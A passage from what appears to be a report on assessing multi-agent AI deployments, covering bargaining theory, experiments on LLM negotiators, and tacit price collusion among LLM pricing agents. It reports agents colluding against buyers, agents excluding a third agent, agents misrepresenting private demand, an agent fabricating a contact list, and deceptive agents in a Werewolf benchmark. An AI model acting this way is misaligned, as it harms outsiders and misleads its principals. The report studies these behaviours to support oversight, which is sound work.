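The theorem doesn't apply if the ranges don't overlap. If both firms know that the factory's value is at least $5,000 and the supplier's cost is at most $4,000, a fixed fee of $4,500 always leaves both better off, and neither has to reveal anything more. An assessor should therefore check whether the ranges overlap before asking for exact figures.

Other exceptions depend on the parties and the market. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. It also cites earlier results showing that the inefficiency disappears as the numbers of buyers and sellers become large. Secrecy is therefore a greater obstacle for a factory with only one possible supplier than for one in a market with many buyers and suppliers.

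### What an unverified statement can convey

The firms could tell each other what they want, but each would have to decide how much to believe. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses this problem for an informed sender and a receiver who acts on what the sender says.

For example, a supplier might stock spare parts for a factory. The factory knows how many it will need, while the supplier knows only that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The supplier wants to stock exactly the number needed, but the factory, which doesn't pay for storage, wants 10 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the number stocked and the number it wants.

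If the supplier believed every figure, the factory would add 10 to its true need. The supplier would learn to subtract 10, and the factory would then exaggerate further, so only a vaguer statement is credible. In the most informative equilibrium, the factory says whether it needs more or fewer than 30 parts, and the supplier stocks the average need in each case, 65 or 15. A factory that needs exactly 30 would like a stock of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it is indifferent between the two messages. A factory that needs less prefers a stock of 15, and one that needs more prefers 65.

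In this version of the model, with a bias b measured as a fraction of the range, N distinguishable messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

A bias of 0.1, as here, allows at most two messages. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven, and a bias of 0.25 or more makes the factory's statement uninformative. Crawford and Sobel show that under more general conditions the receiver still learns only which interval the truth lies in, but can learn more when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

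An assessor who asks firms to rate their agents' risk tolerance from 1 to 10 may therefore learn no more than they would from a yes-or-no question. The model leaves out penalties for lying and the value of a good reputation, either of which could make a firm's statements more credible.

### Evidence that can be checked

A firm can sometimes prove what it says, for example with delivery records. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with an older one in which parties can withhold information but can't lie. In the older approach, silence is informative. Suppose suppliers deliver late 1%, 5% or 10% of the time and can prove it. Those with the 1% rate will prove theirs, so buyers can infer that silent suppliers are late 5% or 10% of the time. Suppliers with the 5% rate then have a reason to prove theirs too, and buyers can infer that any supplier that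 still says nothing is late 10% of the time.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews cases in which this reasoning fails. Disclosure may be costly, the other side may not know whether the evidence exists, or the evidence may also reveal something harmful. *From Design to Disclosure* adds that when full disclosure would let the other side take all the gains, a party with evidence may be worse off than if it had none. This could happen if the other side treats silence as an admission.

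A firm can also choose which true results to show. An agent that passes a compatibility test one time in five has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten private attempts, and the firm can report only the pass. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and report selectively. If the sender would gain from selective reporting, and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running none. An honest firm may therefore benefit from letting the assessor run every test.

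Even a complete and truthful statement can steer the other side's choice. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player chooses between left and right by comparing the worst outcome of each. It goes right, which gives its partner a payoff of 2. If the partner first commits to a particular response to a move left, the worst outcome of going left improves, so the cautious player goes left and its partner gets 3.

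### What language-model agents do with private information

These theories assume that agents think strategically about what to reveal and how to use what they learn. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested whether nine models, none newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, behave this way. In the main experiment, copies of the same model negotiated 2,160 contracts, each setting a quantity of goods and a payment. The buyer knew whether average demand would be 80 units or 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. The benchmark was a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side acts in its own interest and the seller draws correct inferences from the buyer's offers.

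The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available gain. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite, because both sides knew that some contract would benefit them both. But the agents took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. Under the delay penalty the researchers set, the agents lost about a third of the possible gain, compared with under 4% in the benchmark.

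High-demand buyers have a reason to pose as low-demand ones, since a seller who knows that demand is high can ask for more. The researchers classified about 14% of high-demand buyers' turns as attempts to do so, compared with about 1% of low-demand buyers' turns. But the buyers made the fewest attempts when they were impatient, which is when theory predicts the most.

In the experiment, agents known to be impatient received a smaller share of the gain. Buyers received 70.9% when they were patient and the seller wasn't, but only 40.2% when the reverse was true. A firm sets its agent's patience in the prompt, so it could make the agent act more patiently than the firm's finances justify. Both agents knew each other's setting for certain, so the results don't show whether a partner would believe a false claim of patience.

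*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, tested what agents do when they learn the other side's priorities. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, and negotiated ten terms of a car sale. Some received an accurate ranking of their partner's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement and scored completed deals from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal).

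| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| **Buyer only** | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| **Seller only** | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| **Both** | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informed agents' written reasoning showed that they usually understood their partner's priorities. But in completed deals, informing the seller helped the buyer. It may have hurt the seller, though the seller's loss is small enough to be chance. Sellers tended to offer buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. When the two sides preferred different options for a feature such as the warranty, buyers got their choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who accepted the buyer's choice of model or interior got almost no extra money for it. The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared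 about price.

The results change if each failed negotiation counts as 0. Informing only the seller then leaves the buyer's average almost unchanged at about 0.56 and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. Informing both sides raises their combined average only from 0.95 to 0.99. Cosentino and colleagues also required agents to name a concession and a demand before each offer, but this did not clearly improve the deals, and informed pairs reached agreement less often.

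On this evidence, disclosure between agents is a weak remedy. A buyer might lose little by revealing its priorities to such a seller, but it couldn't take the information back if the seller later switched to a more capable model. The same information can still help an assessor predict a bad result, even if the agents can't use it to avoid one.

### Reporting only a verdict

The two firms could give their figures to a trusted assessor, who would tell them only whether an acceptable deal exists. Leaving aside who could fill that role, the firms would learn whether to negotiate without revealing their figures to each other, provided both gave true figures.

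However, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem already allows for a coordinator who receives confidential reports. Even a perfectly trustworthy assessor who can't check the reports can't raise the firms' gains above 84% of the maximum in the uniform example. The assessor can do better by examining evidence, such as the supplier's accounts or the instructions each firm gave its agent.

Verdicts can also leak information. If the factory can change its own figure and request a new verdict as often as it likes, each verdict can halve the range in which the supplier's cost might lie. Ten verdicts can narrow a $10,000 range to about $10. An assessor therefore has to limit repeated requests.

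### Paying for honest reports

Another approach is to set payments so that honesty is each party's best choice. Suppose the deal happens whenever the factory's reported value exceeds the supplier's reported cost. The factory then pays the supplier's reported cost, and the supplier receives the factory's reported value. Each firm's report affects only whether the deal happens, not its own price, so neither gains by lying. But with a value of $8,000 and a cost of $1,000, the factory pays $1,000 and the supplier receives $8,000, so someone else has to provide the other $7,000.

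In the uniform example, the subsidy would average $1,667 per negotiation, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would make every worthwhile deal happen. The firms could also collude to cheat the sponsor by reporting a value of $10,000 and a cost of $0.

With several buyers, an auction can encourage honest bids without a subsidy. If the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding its true value, whatever the others do. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran such an auction with agents that valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The winning agent bid exactly 90 in all 30 runs when it used Llama 4 Scout, but in only one of 30 when it used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, whose winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

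The item went to the right agent every time, so an assessor who checked only the winners would have missed the difference. If the second-highest bid had been 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90. Both models are old, and newer ones may bid more accurately, but an assessor still has to test whether an agent follows the mechanism's incentives.

### Cryptography and sealed hardware

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust an assessor. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes a commitment scheme, in which a sender fixes a value in secret and can later reveal it and prove it hasn't changed. The factory could commit to its highest acceptable fee before negotiating and reveal it to an auditor afterwards. This would prove that the factory hadn't altered the figure, but not that the figure was its true limit.

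With secure multi-party computation, the firms could go further and jointly compute whether their acceptable fees overlap without anyone seeing both figures, but false inputs would still give a false answer. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) applies similar ideas to the procedure itself. Whoever runs the procedure commits to hidden rules, and the participants can find out if those rules are later broken. An assessor might use this to keep its test scenarios secret while proving that it hadn't changed them for a favoured client.

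Specialised hardware can run two agents together in a sealed part of a processor and sign a record of the software it ran. The firms must trust the chip's manufacturer, and each needs proof that the other will deploy the version tested. Unlike a questionnaire, this test lets the assessor see what the agents do. But a factory that could pay $8,000 might submit an agent that refuses any fee above $5,000. The test would correctly predict the refusals without revealing that the factory would rather pay more than lose the part.

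### Disclosure that depends on a commitment

DiGiovanni and Clifton consider information that is safe to share only with a partner that has promised not to misuse it. In their example, two countries dispute a territory. The second could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but they would also discover a weak point that the first could attack, so it refuses. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that the second, being strong, rejects, and they go to war.

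With conditional disclosure, the second country admits inspectors only if the first has verifiably committed to accept an agreed division and not attack. Each side's commitment depends on the other's, and a side that doesn't make the required commitment faces a punishment fixed in advance. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any achievable outcome can then be an equilibrium, provided each party expects at least as much as it could get while being punished. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result doesn't rule this out, because the parties prove their private information instead of just reporting it.

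DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how computer programs could make such commitments by simulating one another. With a small probability ε, each program cooperates without simulating the other, which keeps them from waiting endlessly for each other's answer. A party can exploit this by using a different program, but if ε is 1%, it gains at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff.

A program's code may contain the information its owner wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other but report only what both sides' commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Each owner would still have to prove that its real agent runs the same code as the copy in the box. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current AI systems lack the necessary transparency and ability to commit,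 and that agents from different developers may not understand each other's commitments. The theorem also allows many equilibria, so the factory's and supplier's agents could still disagree about which fee to commit to.

Firms can approximate conditional disclosure with an ordinary contract. The factory and supplier could agree to set the fee halfway between the supplier's cost and the part's value to the factory, and only then open their records to an auditor. The supplier could then show its cost without fear that the factory would use it to demand a lower fee. The auditor would probably find it harder to verify what an idle production line costs the factory than to verify the supplier's cost.

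## When does close agreement between agents cause harm?

An assessor could test every pair of agents in a market, find that all their principals do well, and still approve agents that harm people outside the test. Sellers' agents may stop competing, which harms buyers. Agents that share a risk limit may all withdraw from a market at the same moment, leaving nobody to serve the people who depend on it.

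### Two suppliers and their customers

Suppose two suppliers' agents each set a weekly price for an identical bearing that costs $20 to make. Buyers order from the cheaper supplier, or split their orders if the prices match. At a price of p dollars, they order 100 − p bearings a week. The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they pay.

| | Both charge $30 | Both charge $60 |
|---|---|---|
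| **Bearings sold** | 70 | 40 |
| **Each supplier's profit** | $350 | $800 |
| **Buyers' gain** | $2,450 | $800 |
| **Total gain** | $3,150 | $2,400 |

Raising the price from $30 to $60 earns the suppliers a combined $900 more and costs the buyers $1,650. The loss is larger than the gain because buyers order 30 fewer bearings, and both sides would have gained from those sales.

If the agreed minimum is $500 a week for each supplier, an assessor who considers only the suppliers will approve the agents that charge $60 and reject the ones that charge $30. If buyers must also gain at least $2,000, neither price is acceptable, but $36 is, because each supplier then earns $512 and the buyers gain $2,048.

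The agents can keep the price at $60 without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. An agent that cuts its price to $59 takes every order and earns $1,599 that week instead of $800. But if the other agent responds by charging $30 and both keep charging that price, the first agent earns only $350 a week, and after two such weeks it has lost more than it gained. An agent that expects this response and cares about long-run profit will keep its price at $60.

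### From learning algorithms to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied sellers that used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action will eventually earn. Without communicating, the sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others punished it temporarily, then gradually returned to high prices.

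Later researchers questioned whether this was collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts that some showed high prices can result from too little exploration, where the algorithms never try enough alternatives to find that a lower price would be more profitable. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller makes every sale. Of the 21 pairings that didn't include one unusual algorithm, 20 ended near the competitive price after ten million periods.

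That result offers buyers limited reassurance, because markets in which neither algorithm used its rival's prices took a median of 600,000 periods to become competitive. At one price change a day, that is more than 1,600 years.

Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran what they describe as the first experiment on collusion between language-model pricing agents, using GPT-4. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) summarises their design and repeats part of it. Two sellers set prices for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, but both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the prompt stressed long-run profitability than when it pointed out that undercutting a rival can increase sales. The researchers also rewound finished runs and inserted a worry about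 price wars into an agent's notes. The agent then charged more, which suggests that such reasoning affects prices.

Garra found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt, but in only 29% with the second. Language models may be able to collude, but the extent depends on the model and on a few sentences of instruction.

### Four models in one market

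In most of these experiments, every seller used the same algorithm. Lee instead mixed models from four companies in a market with four sellers, using each company's cheapest model with reasoning set to the minimum. The sellers couldn't communicate and were prompted to maximise long-run profit. Lee ran each of eleven model combinations 20 times, with 200 periods per run, and measured results over the last 50 periods.

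In the next table, a profit score of 0 means sellers earn what they would in one-shot competition, and 1 means they earn what a cartel of all four would. The buyers' score is 1 under competition and 0 under a cartel, so a negative score means buyers do worse than under a cartel. The competitive price is 1.33 and the cartel's price is 2.05.

| Sellers' models | Average price | Profit score | Buyers' score |
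|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Claude** | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| **Four Gemini** | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| **Four DeepSeek** | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| **Four GPT** | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| **One of each** | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

As in the bearing example, buyers lose more than sellers gain. In the units of Lee's model, moving from the competitive price to the cartel's price earns the four sellers about 0.48 in total and costs buyers about 0.66.

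Sellers' profits are a poor guide to how buyers fare. In 14 of the 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices rose so far above the cartel's price that many buyers left the market. The sellers earned less than they would have by competing, yet buyers were worse off than under a cartel. An assessor who saw only the low profits might have concluded that the sellers were competing hard.

The high prices in other markets may not depend on a threat of punishment. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers cut their own price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. These agents seem to have settled on a price and mostly stopped reacting. This differs from the punishments Calvano and colleagues described, and it means a rival can gain by undercutting. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, DeepSeek charged about 3% less and earned more. But DeepSeek stayed slightly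 below a high price and didn't drive it down, so buyers saw only part of the benefit.

### Does variety protect buyers?

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that collusion is fragile once agents differ as they would in real markets. Two agents on a DeepSeek model, both told to value future profits, raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one was told to value only immediate profit, and to 7% when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent prevented lasting collusion. With five language-model sellers, the increase was only 3%.

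However, some differences had little effect. Prices stayed 21% above the competitive level when a larger model faced a smaller one, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one. Prices were also further above the competitive level with three sellers (36%) than with two. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their main tests with the more capable GPT-5-mini, differences between the agents again lowered prices but gave much less protection against high ones. Prices were 57% above the competitive level with two similar agents, 36% with different time horizons and 42% with unequal information. These figures come from only five runs per condition.

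Lee's results also count against relying on variety in general. Markets with mixed models had an average profit score of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for single-model markets, a difference that chance could easily produce. Adding Gemini tended to raise profits, while the market with one of each model was close to competitive. The evidence for most individual combinations is weak because their effects don't remain statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Having four sellers didn't guarantee low prices either, since four Claude agents charged over 40% more than the competitive price.

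How a firm deploys a model can matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period. Agents that saw only a summary and updated a set of price probabilities every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another. An assessor therefore can't conclude that a pricing agent is safe by examining only its model and prompt.

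All of these markets were simulated, and their buyers followed a fixed formula. The German petrol stations described earlier were a real market, although their algorithms were not language models. Margins rose where both local competitors adopted pricing software but not where only one did, which fits the view that differences between sellers can protect buyers.

Giving buyers their own agents might help, but those agents can have weaknesses too. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learn complementary ways to exploit the biases of shopping agents, so consumers lose without any agreement between platforms and sellers. An assessor who tested only the sellers against one another would miss this harm.

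### Shutting out a third agent

Cooperation between two agents can also harm a third that competes for the same resource. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave three agents, A, B and C, one processor to share. Each had a six-hour job followed by a four-hour job. Processor time cost five times as much after the first 20 hours. An agent that finished a job could move one other agent to the front of the queue, but only by going to the back itself.

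When this favour was free, A and C tended to help each other. They used all 20 cheap hours to finish all their work, and B couldn't afford to finish. In four of six trials, A used the favour after its first job, and it never used the favour to help B. With an $80 fee for each favour, the alliance became temporary and shut others out less often.

A test of A and C alone would have shown that they cooperate well. But the experiment is a poor measure of the harm such alliances do, because its rules made it impossible for all three agents to finish. If the agents had taken turns, their first jobs would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and none could have afforded its second job. The alliance let two agents finish instead of none. Whether that is acceptable depends on what B is owed, which can't be determined by counting finished jobs.

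Huang and colleagues also tested three sellers over ten rounds. They counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed well above cost. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, none of five when the prompt advised valuing long-term returns, and three of five when it also described a patient personality. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance. The sellers could send each other messages, so the result is weaker evidence for silent collusion than Lee's.

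### When every agent withdraws at once

Agents can harm outsiders without gaining anything themselves. Suppose 100 haulage firms use agents that refuse any job whose chance of arriving late exceeds a set limit. Each refusal shifts work to the remaining firms and raises the chance that a job will be late by 0.02 percentage points. In one market, every agent's limit is 5%, while in another the limits are spread evenly from 0.1% to 10%, so the average is about the same.

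If a storm raises the chance of lateness to 4%, every firm in the first market keeps working, while about half the firms in the second stop. If the storm raises it to 6%, the first market shuts down, while about a quarter of the firms in the second keep working. A shared limit makes the market steadier in a mild storm and more fragile in a severe one. Any two agents with a 5% limit would agree about every job, so they would score as perfectly compatible in a test of pairs. The factories waiting for parts would bear much of the losses.

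Something similar happened in US financial markets during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. SIPRI's essay attributes the crash partly to escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell within fractions of a second. Staff of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, gave a more detailed account in their official report that September.

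At 2:32 p.m., a large investment fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund had set its algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them, often to one another. Their trading increased the volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. Prices began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

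By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell used systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far, leaving staff to decide whether it was safe to continue. Many firms then offered worse prices or withdrew altogether. Each had a sensible reason to stop, since it couldn't be sure that its data were correct or that its trades would stand. But together, the withdrawals left investors with almost nobody to trade with, and some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

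The causes of the initial fall remain disputed. The exchange that ran the futures market argued that the fund's orders were only a small part of the day's trading. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but experts disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. A 2017 study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as futures prices fell, which is evidence against a sudden change in their behaviour as the cause. There is much less dispute about whether firms withdrew from trading in shares.

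Language-model agents could bring similar problems to slower markets. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) imagine shopping agents that all switch to an energy supplier after it cuts its price slightly. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to another supplier, which then raises its price too.

Sun and colleagues found that six language models varied less in risk attitude than people did. This makes simultaneous withdrawal more plausible, but it is weak evidence that agents will withdraw together, because the tests didn't expose a population of agents to a common shock. Agents with the same attitude may also judge the danger differently, as the models' widely varying danger ratings suggest, and so withdraw at different times. Agents on very different models will still withdraw together if their owners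 all copy the same 5% limit from an industry template. Variety among six models also offers little protection if nearly every firm uses the same one.

### Testing for harm to outsiders

Since the working definition covers affected outsiders, an assessor should start by listing them. For pricing agents, the test should record what buyers pay and how much they buy, alongside the sellers' profits. Researchers can calculate a competitive price in a simulation because they know the costs and demand. In a real market, an assessor might compare the agents' prices with prices before the firms adopted the agents, after allowing for changes in costs.

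The test also has to last long enough. In Keppo and colleagues' study, pairs of similar DeepSeek agents took an average of 195 rounds to settle on high prices, and groups of four took 542, so a 50-round test could have ended before that happened.

To check whether agents would all withdraw at once, the assessor needs to run the whole population, or a smaller one with the same mix of models, instructions and risk limits. The assessor should give every agent the same bad news, such as a storm warning or a sudden fall in prices, and record how many continue to serve outsiders. Repeating the test with different mixes is worthwhile because a single model can change a whole market's behavior. In Lee's experiment, prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT sellers but in only 11 of 100 runs with them.

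The assessor should also make the shocks more severe until outsiders fall below their minimum. If an assessor tested the haulage market only in storms that raised the chance of lateness to 4%, the shared 5% limit would look safer than varied limits.

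## Who should carry out the assessment?

A haulage firm cannot test alone whether 100 firms' agents would all stop work in the same storm, because it controls only its own agent. The firms also have little reason to pay for the test, since much of the harm from a stoppage falls on factories waiting for parts.

The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* from Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. To consider who can act on such problems, the paper sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

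Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. It can inspect them, change their instructions, test them together and shut them down. Even so, it will miss some failures if it tests each agent alone. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which one agent made up a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should hold 93 contacts. The rest of the group treated the file as evidence that the list had existed and tried to recover it, although people kept telling them there had never been a list.

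Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. Each organisation still controls only its own agents, but whoever runs the framework can require joint tests, keep common logs and suspend an agent. Without a shared test, no participant can evaluate the whole system, because it can't inspect the others' agents or copy them into a test. Reid and colleagues call this a joint evaluation gap. A firm can build stand-ins for the agents it expects to meet, but the results are only as good as its guesses about them. Even when firms agree to test together, their vendors may follow different technical standards.

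In open environments, agents meet without any common authority. An organisation can limit what its own agent can do, or let it deal only with partners that have voluntarily adopted the same standards. It can't close the remaining gaps alone, because nobody can issue identities to all agents, reliably revoke those identities, or halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. A single example can show that an unfamiliar agent is capable of something harmful, but if its owner has a reason to hide an ability, no practical number of tests can show that the ability is absent.

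A firm partly chooses its tier. If the factory buys from the supplier under a contract that covers both agents, the two firms are in the federated tier and can arrange a joint test. If the factory's agent finds an unknown supplier on the web, the factory is in the open tier and nobody will have tested the two agents together.

### Comparing the candidates

The factory knows more about its own agent than anyone else does because it has the instructions, the logs and the private figures. It can withdraw the agent at once, and it loses money when the part doesn't arrive. But it can't examine the supplier's agent, and it may profit from behaviour that an assessor ought to report. Collusion usually benefits the firms whose agents collude, so Reid and colleagues conclude that the shared agreement must require safeguards against it.

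The supplier's agent could instead assess the factory's agent when the two meet. Unlike an earlier test, this would examine the version that is present. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A certificate from the previous month would not prevent this mistake, but a seller's agent could by asking for fresh proof of authority before closing.

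However, an agent may be a poor judge of a partner that is trying to deceive it. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a benchmark based on the game Werewolf, in which agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games. The game is roughly balanced for competent human players. A partner can also keep its promises in small deals and then break them in a large one. Neither agent has much reason to consider how their deal will affect anyone else.

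If the agents trade through a marketplace, its operator sees the offers from both sides. It can test agents together before admitting them, watch for prices that rise in step, and suspend the sellers involved. But its income may depend on the behaviour it is supposed to police. Suppose the operator of the earlier bearing market takes 5% of sales. If both suppliers charge $30, buyers spend $2,100 a week and the operator earns $105. If both charge $60, buyers spend $2,400 and the operator earns $120. It gains $15 from a price rise that costs buyers $1,650. An operator still has a reason to intervene if it could lose those buyers to a rival marketplace, but that reason is much weaker for a dominant operator.

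An independent auditor can examine both firms' confidential records and give each firm only the verdict. It can also compare the pair of agents with other pairs it has tested. But it sees only what the firms or the law allow it to see, and it can't stop anyone from using an agent that fails. Its judgement may also depend on who pays it.

An insurer that covers failed deliveries loses money when it misjudges the risk. It can also pool its clients' delivery records. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 deliveries without a failure, as calculated earlier. One factory might need years to complete that many, but 50 similar clients could do it with 60 each. If a failure costs $8,000, lowering the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the highest plausible average claim from $80 to $8 per delivery, so the insurer can charge less for the policy.

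This works only if the clients' agents are alike, but then one faulty model update could produce claims from all of them at once. Insurers also have no financial reason to look for harm that never leads to a claim. The high bearing price, for example, would cost the suppliers' insurer nothing unless the buyers sued successfully and the policy covered the damages.

A regulator can demand records, order tests and act for buyers who have no agent in the negotiation. Competition authorities already investigate several firms at once. But a regulator usually knows less about the agents than the firms do, it may lack authority over firms in other countries, and it can't test every pairing in a large market itself. A standards body can save firms from designing a new test for each partner, but its standards aren't binding until a contract or law adopts them.

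| Assessor | Access to information | Incentive to find problems | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deploying organisation** | Full for its own agent, little for others | Strong for its own losses, weak for outsiders' | Can change or withdraw its own agent |
| **Counterparty's agent** | Whatever the partner shows it | Strong for its own principal, weak for outsiders | Can refuse the deal |
| **Platform operator** | Both sides' offers and deals, but not their private limits | Depends on its fees and its competitors | Can suspend either agent |
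| **Independent auditor** | Whatever a contract or law opens to it | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Can withhold approval |
| **Insurer** | Clients' records and claims | Strong for insured losses, weak for others | Can raise the premium or refuse cover |
| **Regulator** | Whatever the law lets it demand | A duty to the public, but no direct loss | Can order tests, fines or withdrawal |
| **Standards body** | Members' expertise, but few private records | Depends on which firms take part | None until a contract or law adopts its standard |

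No candidate does well on every criterion, but they can divide the work. The factory and the supplier can each document their own agent, a platform or auditor with access to both agents can run the joint test, and someone independent of both firms can check a sample of the results.

### Choosing and paying auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how much an auditor's incentives matter. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit pollution audits. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor.

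The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed several rules. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other technicians remeasured some of the same chimneys to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result wasn't simply due to more honest people taking part. Because the researchers changed the rules all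 at once, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

An auditor of AI agents would face a similar temptation if the factory hired it and could hire someone else next year. Splitting the bill between the factory and the supplier gives the auditor a reason not to favour either firm, but both may want a favourable verdict because both want to trade. Two suppliers whose agents keep the price of bearings at $60 would also willingly share the cost of an audit that approved them.

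Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would weaken that incentive, and penalizing false approvals caught by repeat tests could deter dishonesty. If a false approval earns an auditor $2,000 in later business and repeat tests catch one in ten, the penalty has to be above $20,000 to make false approvals unprofitable on average.

Repeat tests are harder to interpret for agents than for chimneys. In Gujarat, a second technician could measure the same pollutant against the same legal limit, but two honest auditors of a purchasing agent might choose different partners, scenarios or minimum gains and reach opposite verdicts. A repeat test therefore needs to use the original scenarios and software versions. It can then show whether the auditor reported the results truthfully, but not whether the scenarios were well chosen.

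### Collision avoidance in aviation

Airliners avoid collisions using a standard system called TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). When two airliners are on a collision course, their TCAS II units must agree within seconds on which aircraft will climb and which will descend, even if the aircraft belong to different companies. This is the same problem that the two oncoming drivers faced in the earlier example.

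A TCAS unit exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time until their closest approach, essentially by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, it warns the pilots of possible danger when that time falls to about 48 seconds and tells them to manoeuvre at about 35 seconds. To choose the manoeuvre, it projects the other aircraft's path and calculates the vertical separation that climbing or descending would produce. It avoids manoeuvres that cross the other aircraft's altitude if another would give enough separation.

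Once a unit has chosen to climb, it sends the other unit a message that rules out climbing. A unit that receives this message before choosing normally chooses to descend. Occasionally, both units choose the same direction at the same moment. The unit with the higher transponder address, a number that identifies each aircraft, then reverses its choice. Both units repeat their messages every second while the instruction lasts.

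Manufacturers build to a common standard, and engineers test the standard's logic on large numbers of simulated encounters, so nobody has to test every pair of aircraft. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, used an encounter generator from the US Federal Aviation Administration to evaluate one revision. New designs also have to work with old ones. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, accepts a newer system, ACAS X, as an alternative that remains fully interoperable with TCAS version 7.1 (*Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*).

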